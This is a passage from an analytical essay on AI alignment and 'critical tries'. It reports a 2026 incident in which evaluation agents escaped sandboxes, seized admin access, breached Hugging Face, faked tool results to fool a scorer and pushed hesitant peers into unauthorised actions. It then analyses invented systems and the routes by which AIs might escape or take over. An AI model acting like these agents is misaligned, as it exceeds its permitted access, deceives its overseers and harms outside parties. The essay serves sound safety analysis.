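| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for a file | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
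| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out |
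| 13–19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents and blocked the test |

The block came sixty-nine days after the first note. Hugging Face had far less reason to expect an attack from OpenAI's models, yet it shut the agents out about two days after they could first run commands on its servers.

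Luck may have helped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Activity had already fallen a long way before Hugging Face locked out the rest.

OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But staff had already seen warning signs in May and June without understanding them, so one more alert might not have been enough.

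### The cases that followed

In August OpenAI promised stricter isolation for its research models. Less than four weeks later it had to pause again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI gave this account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November document that sets out its staged reviews.

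Similar incidents have involved other models and companies. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. Anthropic has disclosed that its agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters story. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions.

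### Whether the agents escaped

Under the definition that requires an ability to take over the world, none of the systems in these escapes was critical. When Hugging Face cut the agents off, at least one of them assumed the error was temporary and decided to wait for the service to recover.

The incidents are harder to classify under the lower thresholds. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, but OpenAI's account describes no self-exfiltration. The models kept running on OpenAI's computers and sent their commands from there, so OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time by switching them off, if it had known it needed to.

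Most of the harm was also repairable. Hugging Face replaced its passwords and keys and rebuilt the affected machines, though nobody can take back data that an agent has copied. The damage fell far short of what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm.

An AI that can't copy itself out might still leave behind things that later models can use, so switching it off may not end the effects of what it did. On 19 July a different research model, from the same family as Astra, came across a key and some code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. No copy of the earlier model had to survive. To clean up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages.

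### Access or ability

The escape depended on both the agents' skill and their environment. OpenAI thought it had placed the agents where they could not reach the internet, and a weaker model would probably have stayed there. These agents were good enough at finding flaws to change their own position, as Stix and colleagues warned that future AIs might do. But they also needed something to attack, and the environment included a shared package service, which OpenAI has since removed.

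The surroundings affected what the agents tended to do, as well as what they could do. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT normally uses could cut this tendency more than a hundredfold, without any change to its weights.

Cutting each agent's chance of starting a break-out a hundredfold reduces the risk less in a large experiment than it does for a single agent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting a break-out, at least one is practically certain to do so. If each agent's chance is cut to 0.01%, there is still a 63% chance that at least one does. In July, a break-out often needed only one agent to start it, because agents posted what they found and others copied it.

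The incident is a problem for any plan that treats testing as the safe stage before deployment. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models were. To measure this accurately, it gave them hacking tasks, very large budgets and fewer safeguards than any customer's copy would have. The test may well have given these models more opportunity to cause harm than they had ever had before.

### Twelve hundred agents

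The collective definition fits the July events better than the others, although the group was far from able to take over the world. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents with little budget left, persuading them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

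The agents were far from perfectly coordinated. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. But they were improving. Within five days of setting up the new message board, some had begun signing messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them.

Earlier arguments about AIs failing together mostly concern flaws they share from training. In July, the agents also failed together because they influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. A developer who had tested the first agent alone might have concluded that it respected the limits of its task.

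Of 533 agents established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI quotes agents that called the hacking unethical and left, and says a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. It gives no example of an agent that warned a human, though an agent in a sandbox may have had no obvious way to do so. The honest agents here mostly just left, which bears on the hope that one honest AI could expose a conspiracy.

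None of this shows that AIs from rival companies would cooperate in the same way. Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, the others came from the same developer, and all of the agents were taking the same exam.

Journalist Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that countering rogue AI with friendly AI fell short in a real-world test. That seems too harsh on Hugging Face, whose AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion and whose AI analysis reconstructed it in hours rather than the usual days. But it had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests as though it were the attacker.

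He has a better case about the investigation. METR had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. The model's analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

### Kokotajlo's test

In the 2025 discussion under Barak's post, Kokotajlo said people would have several chances to learn only if AIs repeatedly schemed against their developer, taking over its data centre or winning its leaders' trust, and people caught them each time.

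The 2026 cases meet some of this. They happened more than once, and people caught the agents. In July the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which is at least part of a data centre. But nothing suggests they tried to win the trust of OpenAI's leaders.

The largest gap between these agents and the definitions is scheming. The agents were pursuing a good score, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". They did try to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and easy to spot. But the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also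 set out their plans in reasoning that their developer could read, which a competent schemer would be unlikely to do.

Still, some agents drifted from their tasks and began gathering access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. An AI can evidently start collecting power without valuing it for its own sake.

The earlier formula for when an AI would attempt a takeover helps explain why these agents were so reckless. An agent with an impossible task expects to fail the test if it complies, and it can do no worse by cheating. Its threshold is therefore zero, so cheating is worth trying even if the chance of success is tiny. The recruiters seem to have understood this. They pressured agents that had already seen a flag and so mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail them anyway.

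OpenAI now wants to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely. If success is worth 100, failure 0 and an honest report 50, a model does better by continuing only when its chance of success is above 50%. Without the reward for reporting, any chance above zero would be enough. This is a sensible remedy for what went wrong in July, but it would do much less about a power-seeking AI, because no reward for reporting a broken task would match what that AI expected to gain.

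So the July agents are like the impatient AI in the earlier comparison, but more extreme, because they had nothing to lose by acting at once. Catching them provides little evidence about a patient AI that has good reason to wait.

### Correctable tries or last warnings

On the hopeful reading, trial and error worked here as Barak expected. The agents caused moderate harm and people stopped them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then locked away the model, delayed some of its training, extended its monitoring and published a 37-page technical account. Other companies can learn from that account. The misbehaviour was also easy to see in the agents' reasoning once somebody looked.

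On the more pessimistic reading, people may not get many more warnings that are this clear and do so little harm. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. No single company could switch off an open model running on somebody else's computers. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and training them not to cheat in visible ways might not stop them from cheating in less visible ways.

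The two readings mostly agree about July. People had plenty of power to correct the failure but almost didn't use it, because the staff who received the warnings did not see how serious they were. The readings differ on whether the next failures will be as visible and whether companies will react faster. The September pause is mixed evidence on how fast companies will react. A research model got internet access again within weeks of OpenAI's promised reforms, but OpenAI describes the access as limited and stopped its most capable models in response.

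The incident wasn't critical under the definition based on the last chance to change course, because OpenAI could still stop and did. Under that definition, the warning signs OpenAI missed in May and June are more worrying than anything the agents did to Hugging Face.

### Who gets to investigate

Several facts that would help decide between the two readings are still missing. METR's team did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI let METR see more than a thousand full transcripts and invited its team back twice, but it chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed to only seven questions and could redact any non-public information. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with access to the models and their training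 data.

It is unclear whether the law allows a government to insist on answers. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such testing. By December the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies, according to Reuters, which cited Bloomberg.

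The lawyers' argument looks stronger for the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. But the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. If the exemption covers that model, the Act would not apply at the stage where nearly all of the agents broke out.

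## One worked case under every definition

To compare the five definitions on the same facts, take an invented case with three parts:

- System A is a moderately capable model. It writes code about as well as a competent engineer, but it couldn't break into a well-defended computer. Its developer has made it an administrator of the cluster where the company trains new models, so A can copy files to the outside world, change training jobs and delete logs.
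- System B is far more capable. With an internet connection and a lot of computing power it could take over the world easily, and in many different ways. It has neither. It answers typed questions from six members of staff and has no tools.
- Group C is ten thousand ordinary agents that run payments and the power supply in most large countries. They use models from three developers, and no agent controls more than a small part of either service. But if the agents from any two developers stopped working for people at the same time, both services would fail.

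Nobody knows whether any of these systems is aligned.

The three parts also differ in how the AIs would gain power. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describes a range of ways to lose control. At one end, an AI that people have trusted with almost nothing breaks out of a laboratory. At the other, AIs turn on people who have willingly handed them nearly every important job. B is near the first end and C is near the second. A has modest abilities but a lot of trust, and the power that people hand over makes going rogue easier. For example, an AI that does most of a company's security work is well placed to sabotage it.

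| Definition | What is critical | What must be aligned | By when | To what standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to take over | B | B | Before its first run | Safe with any option |
| Able to escape, resist correction or do irreversible harm | B, and A with its administrator rights | Both | B before its first run, A before it gets access | Safe in the situations met |
| Placed where nobody could undo misbehaviour | A's job on the cluster, and B's conversations if B is very persuasive | A, and perhaps B | Before access | Safe in the situations met |
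| Able to take over as a group | C, and possibly A and B as a pair | Agents from at least two of the three developers; A or B | Before wide adoption; for the pair, before A and B can communicate | Not all failing together |
| Last chance to change course | The period when people can still manage without C | C, and the companies and laws that govern it | Before wide adoption | Not all failing together, with people able to step back in |

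### System A has little skill and a lot of access

A is nowhere near able to take over the world, so it isn't critical under the takeover definition, whatever its motives. It is the clearest case of the three under the positional definition, because it could corrupt the training of the company's next model and then delete the evidence.

The lower thresholds could give either answer, depending on how evaluators test A. It can't break out of a sealed test environment, but if they test it with its real administrator rights, it can escape with a single copy command. The table assumes A is tested with those rights, since that is the version the company will run.

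The harm A could do also depends on what the cluster is training. If A corrupted a spam filter, the company would eventually notice and train another, but undetected sabotage of B could be irreversible. A's job could therefore become critical just because someone scheduled a different training run.

The deadline is when the company grants the rights. Until then, staff can run A on an isolated machine, watch it fail and correct it. They can also build a fake cluster, give A thousands of administrative tasks there and change one detail at a time to find out what triggers bad behaviour. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, thinks such experiments could be extremely powerful, because researchers can run them at computer speed and in far greater numbers than experiments on people. The experiments should work better on A than on B, because B is more likely to recognise a fake cluster.

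### System B has a lot of skill and almost no access

Whether B is already able to take over depends on what "able" means. If it means that B would succeed by trying today, B is critical only if it can persuade the staff to give it what it needs. Yudkowsky's 2022 list on MIRI's site includes a system of this kind, and B has six people it could try to persuade. If "able" means that B would succeed with ordinary tools, B is critical even if it can't persuade anyone. The table's deadline, before the first run, is cautious on either reading, because the developer won't know how persuasive B is until somebody has talked to it.

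Some of the lower thresholds don't require tools. B could resist retraining by acting as though the retraining had worked. It could also affect the world through its answers. If a staff member runs a program they asked B to write, the program can access whatever that person's computer can access.

Under the positional definition, B may be safe for now, whatever its motives, if it isn't especially persuasive and the staff treat its answers with suspicion and never run its code. Its motives start to matter when the company gives it tools or the staff become less careful.

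*Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky, 2016) sets the strictest standard in the table. The test is whether an AI would still be safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it wouldn't, its developers should treat that as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such power. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA discovering that a rocket's engines would explode during an alignment of four planets. The engineers would fix the program even if no such alignment was due for a century. An AI without perfect values could still pass the test by noticing that it had gained new powers and pausing until somebody approved their use.

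Carlsmith replies that people don't hold one another to this standard. Societies prevent crime partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it hard to get away with, and hardly anyone would be trustworthy with unlimited power. He therefore wants to judge an AI's safety relative to its abilities and surroundings.

For A, Carlsmith's standard seems more sensible, because A will never be close to omnipotent and its developer wants it for a particular job. For B, the two standards are nearly the same once it can get its own access, because it could then put itself in almost any situation.

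Giving B perfect values wouldn't keep people in control either, though the future might still turn out well. In his essay on human-like motives, Carlsmith points out that an AI with exactly the right long-term aims would have much the same reasons to take over as one with the wrong aims.

### Group C has ordinary members and a great deal of power

None of the agents in C is critical alone. Each controls a small part of the system, and engineers can restart that part if it fails. The positional definition doesn't change this, because a power grid can be high-stakes even if mistakes in some jobs on it can be reversed.

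Under the collective definition, C becomes critical when people could no longer recover if many of the agents failed together. Suppose that restarting the grids by hand would take 400 trained operators in each country, and that a country has 1,000 when it adopts C. Because the operators have nothing to do, their number falls by a fifth each year. About 410 are left after four years, and the number drops below 400 a few weeks later. If the country couldn't survive a long blackout, and most other large countries were in the same position, C would become critical at about that point, even though the agents would be no more capable than before.

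The last chance to change course comes earlier. If training new operators takes two years, the country has to start training them about two years after adopting C to avoid ever depending on C's good behaviour. At that point it would still have about 640 operators, C would probably be working well, and the training budget would look like an obvious cut.

Dependence alone isn't enough to make a group critical. A commenter under *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* imagines telling people decades ago that everyone would one day rely on an AI in their phone to find the grocery store. Those people might well have feared that such a system could take control of the world, but nobody worries that copies of Siri will conspire to send everyone the wrong way. A reply says that Siri can't coordinate in any threatening way. The comparison with Siri is less reassuring about C, whose agents could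 do serious damage by failing at the same time, even if they never communicated.

A and B might also be critical as a pair. B knows how to take over but has no access, while A has access but wouldn't know what to do with it. If the company asks B to review A's commands, B could tell A how to connect B to the internet. Evaluators who tested each system separately could correctly conclude that neither could take over from its present position, and still miss the danger. One aligned system would be enough to prevent the takeover, provided the other couldn't trick it.

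### Which definitions imply others

An AI that can take over by itself is a group of one, as Carlsmith notes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Any AI that is critical under the takeover definition is therefore also critical under the collective definition, so the first group able to take over can't arrive later than the first single AI that can. An AI that could defeat everyone could also stop people from correcting it, so the lower thresholds can't be reached later than single-system takeover either.

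These implications don't work in reverse. C might be able to bring down the world's payments and power even though none of its agents could do so alone. A can do irreversible harm without being able to take over anything larger than a cluster.

By definition, B is also in a critical position if it could take over from where it is now, but not if it would first need tools.

If the last chance to change course means the last one people can count on, it can't come after the first group able to take over exists, because from then on people can change course only if enough of the group's members let them. In C's case the last chance comes about two years earlier. It could also come when no AI is able to take over, for example if a government gave up the legal power to restrict AI and couldn't get it back.

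### Which points come first and which people can avoid

A critical position like A's will probably come first, because a company can create one by changing an existing model's permissions. It can also create one by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters that nobody had granted them. Systems have also met some lower thresholds, since OpenAI judged in September that Astra met the company's Critical level for cyber capability.

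The remaining order follows partly from logic, because the last chance comes no later than the first dangerous group, which comes no later than the first dangerous single system. But logic doesn't determine the gaps between them. If progress is slow, people might live with groups like C for decades before anything like B exists, while very fast progress could mean that B arrives first and is the first dangerous group by itself.

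A's position is the easiest to avoid. The company could require a person to approve every change to a training job, or give A rights over only the machines it is working on. Either measure would slow A down, but no other company would have to agree to it.

Avoiding B is harder. One way is not to build it, which Carlsmith calls avoiding the alignment problem. Another is to make everyone else strong enough that B couldn't take over even with tools. The company in the invented case has instead built B and confined it. This is close to what Carlsmith calls handling the problem, where people stay safe but give up most of what the AI could do for them. The company could keep this up as long as it was content with typed answers, but a rival with a similar model might want more.

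C is the hardest to avoid, because thousands of banks and power companies adopt it separately, each for good reasons. But it may be fairly cheap to make C's failure recoverable. A country could keep 400 operators on the payroll and have them run the grid by hand for one weekend a year. This would postpone the last chance to change course for as long as the country kept funding it.

### Passing one point safely

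Suppose A runs the cluster for a year and does nothing wrong. The company then gives B tools, and a few years later most large countries depend on C. A's record is some evidence of how B will behave, especially if the company trained both the same way. But B has options that A never had, and nobody can learn from A whether three different developers have made the same mistake.

How much a safe year settles depends on what could go wrong at each point. Say there is a 90% chance of passing each of the three points. If the chances are independent, the chance of passing all three is

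0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

After A's good year, the chance of passing all three points rises to 81%, because only two are left. If all three instead depend on a single training method that has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance of passing them all starts at 90%. It rises to 100% after A's good year if that year would certainly have revealed an unsound method. The truth is probably between these extremes, and a patient AI might behave well for a year even if its training method was unsound.

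The method that worked on A might also be fragile. In the list on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky notes that most neural networks used a complicated component called a sigmoid, which passes the training signal through many layers very poorly. Researchers took decades to discover and adopt a very simple replacement that works much better. He expects people to face the first critical try with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids. A method like that could be good enough for A and fail on B.

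Even complete success with B would leave other dangers. Carlsmith notes that a company could learn to use a superintelligence safely but still be too late, because another company's AI had already escaped, the careful company had too little power, or its methods were too slow for the race it was in. He still thinks this success is the right goal, since people would then have very capable help with the next system, which might include a warning that nobody knows how to build it safely.

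*What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* similarly distinguishes two goals. The nearer one is to build a system that does alignment research better than people do, and the larger one is to align all future AI systems.

People disagree about whether the series of critical points ever ends. In the discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Sam Marks says it will end after a finite number of rounds, either in a catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that will deal with the problem properly from then on. Another commenter doubts that a handover would end it, because most of the later increases in AI ability would happen after people had stopped contributing much. Making one AI that loves people does seem much easier than making a swarm of competing AIs that build only loving successors, forever, though the AIs might be far better at this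 task than people are. If Marks is right, the handover would be the last critical point for which people were responsible, and B's good behaviour as a question-answering system wouldn't show that it was ready to take over.

### Changing definitions in the middle of an argument

It is easy to make AI takeover look both unavoidable and almost certain by using one definition for the first half of an argument and another for the second half. For example:

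1. People will depend on powerful AIs to run the economy and to guard one another, so it will be very hard to avoid having AIs that are able to take over.
2. AIs that are able to take over will do so if they have even slight ambitions that power would serve.
3. Developers can't remove every slight ambition of this kind.
4. So an AI takeover will be very hard to avoid.

Each premise is plausible on some reading, but "able to take over" means something different in each. Premise 1 is plausible for groups like C, while Premise 2 is plausible for a single system like B once it has tools and can take over with little effort or risk. The argument doesn't show that the AIs that are hard to avoid are the same ones that need only slight ambition to take over.

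Yudkowsky and Soares make a serious case for premise 3, arguing that an AI with a large mixture of odd preferences will probably have at least one that more resources would always help satisfy. Carlsmith replies that such a preference gives the AI only *some* reason to seize power, which is enough only if taking over has practically no downside for it. That might be true of B but is unlikely for an agent in C.

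The earlier formula for going rogue shows how large the difference can be. With the same made-up values (50 for carrying on with its work and a loss of 100 for failing), B will try to take power if it values power at more than about 52, because it is almost certain to succeed.

An agent in C needs the agents of at least one other developer to join in. If each of the other two developers' agents would do so with a 30% chance, independently, the chance of success is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Suppose the agent also has to do things it dislikes, at a cost of 20. It will try only if its share, P, satisfies

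0.51 × (P − 20) − 0.49 × 100 > 50

which means that P must be above about 214. If it expects to keep half of the power, the whole must be worth about 428 to it, roughly eight times as much as B needs. If the other agents were almost certain to join, the figure would fall to about 140. So the ambition needed depends heavily on how easily the agents can coordinate, which premise 1 doesn't mention.

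A repaired version has to supply this missing step and keep to one definition throughout:

1. At some point a group of AIs will be able to take over together.
2. Its members will find this *easy*: they can coordinate, they are almost certain to succeed, and they have many ways of doing it.
3. Enough of them will be misaligned at the same time, and each will prefer its share of the power to carrying on with its work.
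4. They will prefer this plan to any deal that people, or other AIs, could offer them.
5. So the group will probably take over.

This argument is valid, and Carlsmith accepts that if a group of AIs could take over easily, its motives would be easier to predict, just as with a single AI. But premises 2 to 4 need evidence. For C, someone would have to show that ordinary agents from three companies can reach an agreement unnoticed, and that the companies' training methods share a flaw. Another version involves no coordination. Each AI can easily go rogue alone, and people lose control because many of them do. This version doesn't apply to C as described, because engineers would shut down and replace any agent that acted alone.

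Someone who wants to keep the point about slight ambition can instead repair the argument by using the single-system definition throughout. They would have to show that one AI will get far enough ahead of everyone else to take over easily, perhaps because progress at the end is extremely fast. They couldn't also rely on the claim that it's hard to avoid depending on many AIs.

Optimists can make the opposite mistake. If the power companies have seen agents in C fail hundreds of times and restarted each one within minutes, optimists may conclude that people have had hundreds of tries at aligning C and can survive its failures. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* calls this a fallacy of composition, because the parts of a project can be survivable when the whole is not. The companies restarted those agents while the rest of the grid was working, so the restarts are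 poor evidence of what would happen if most of the agents failed on the same afternoon.
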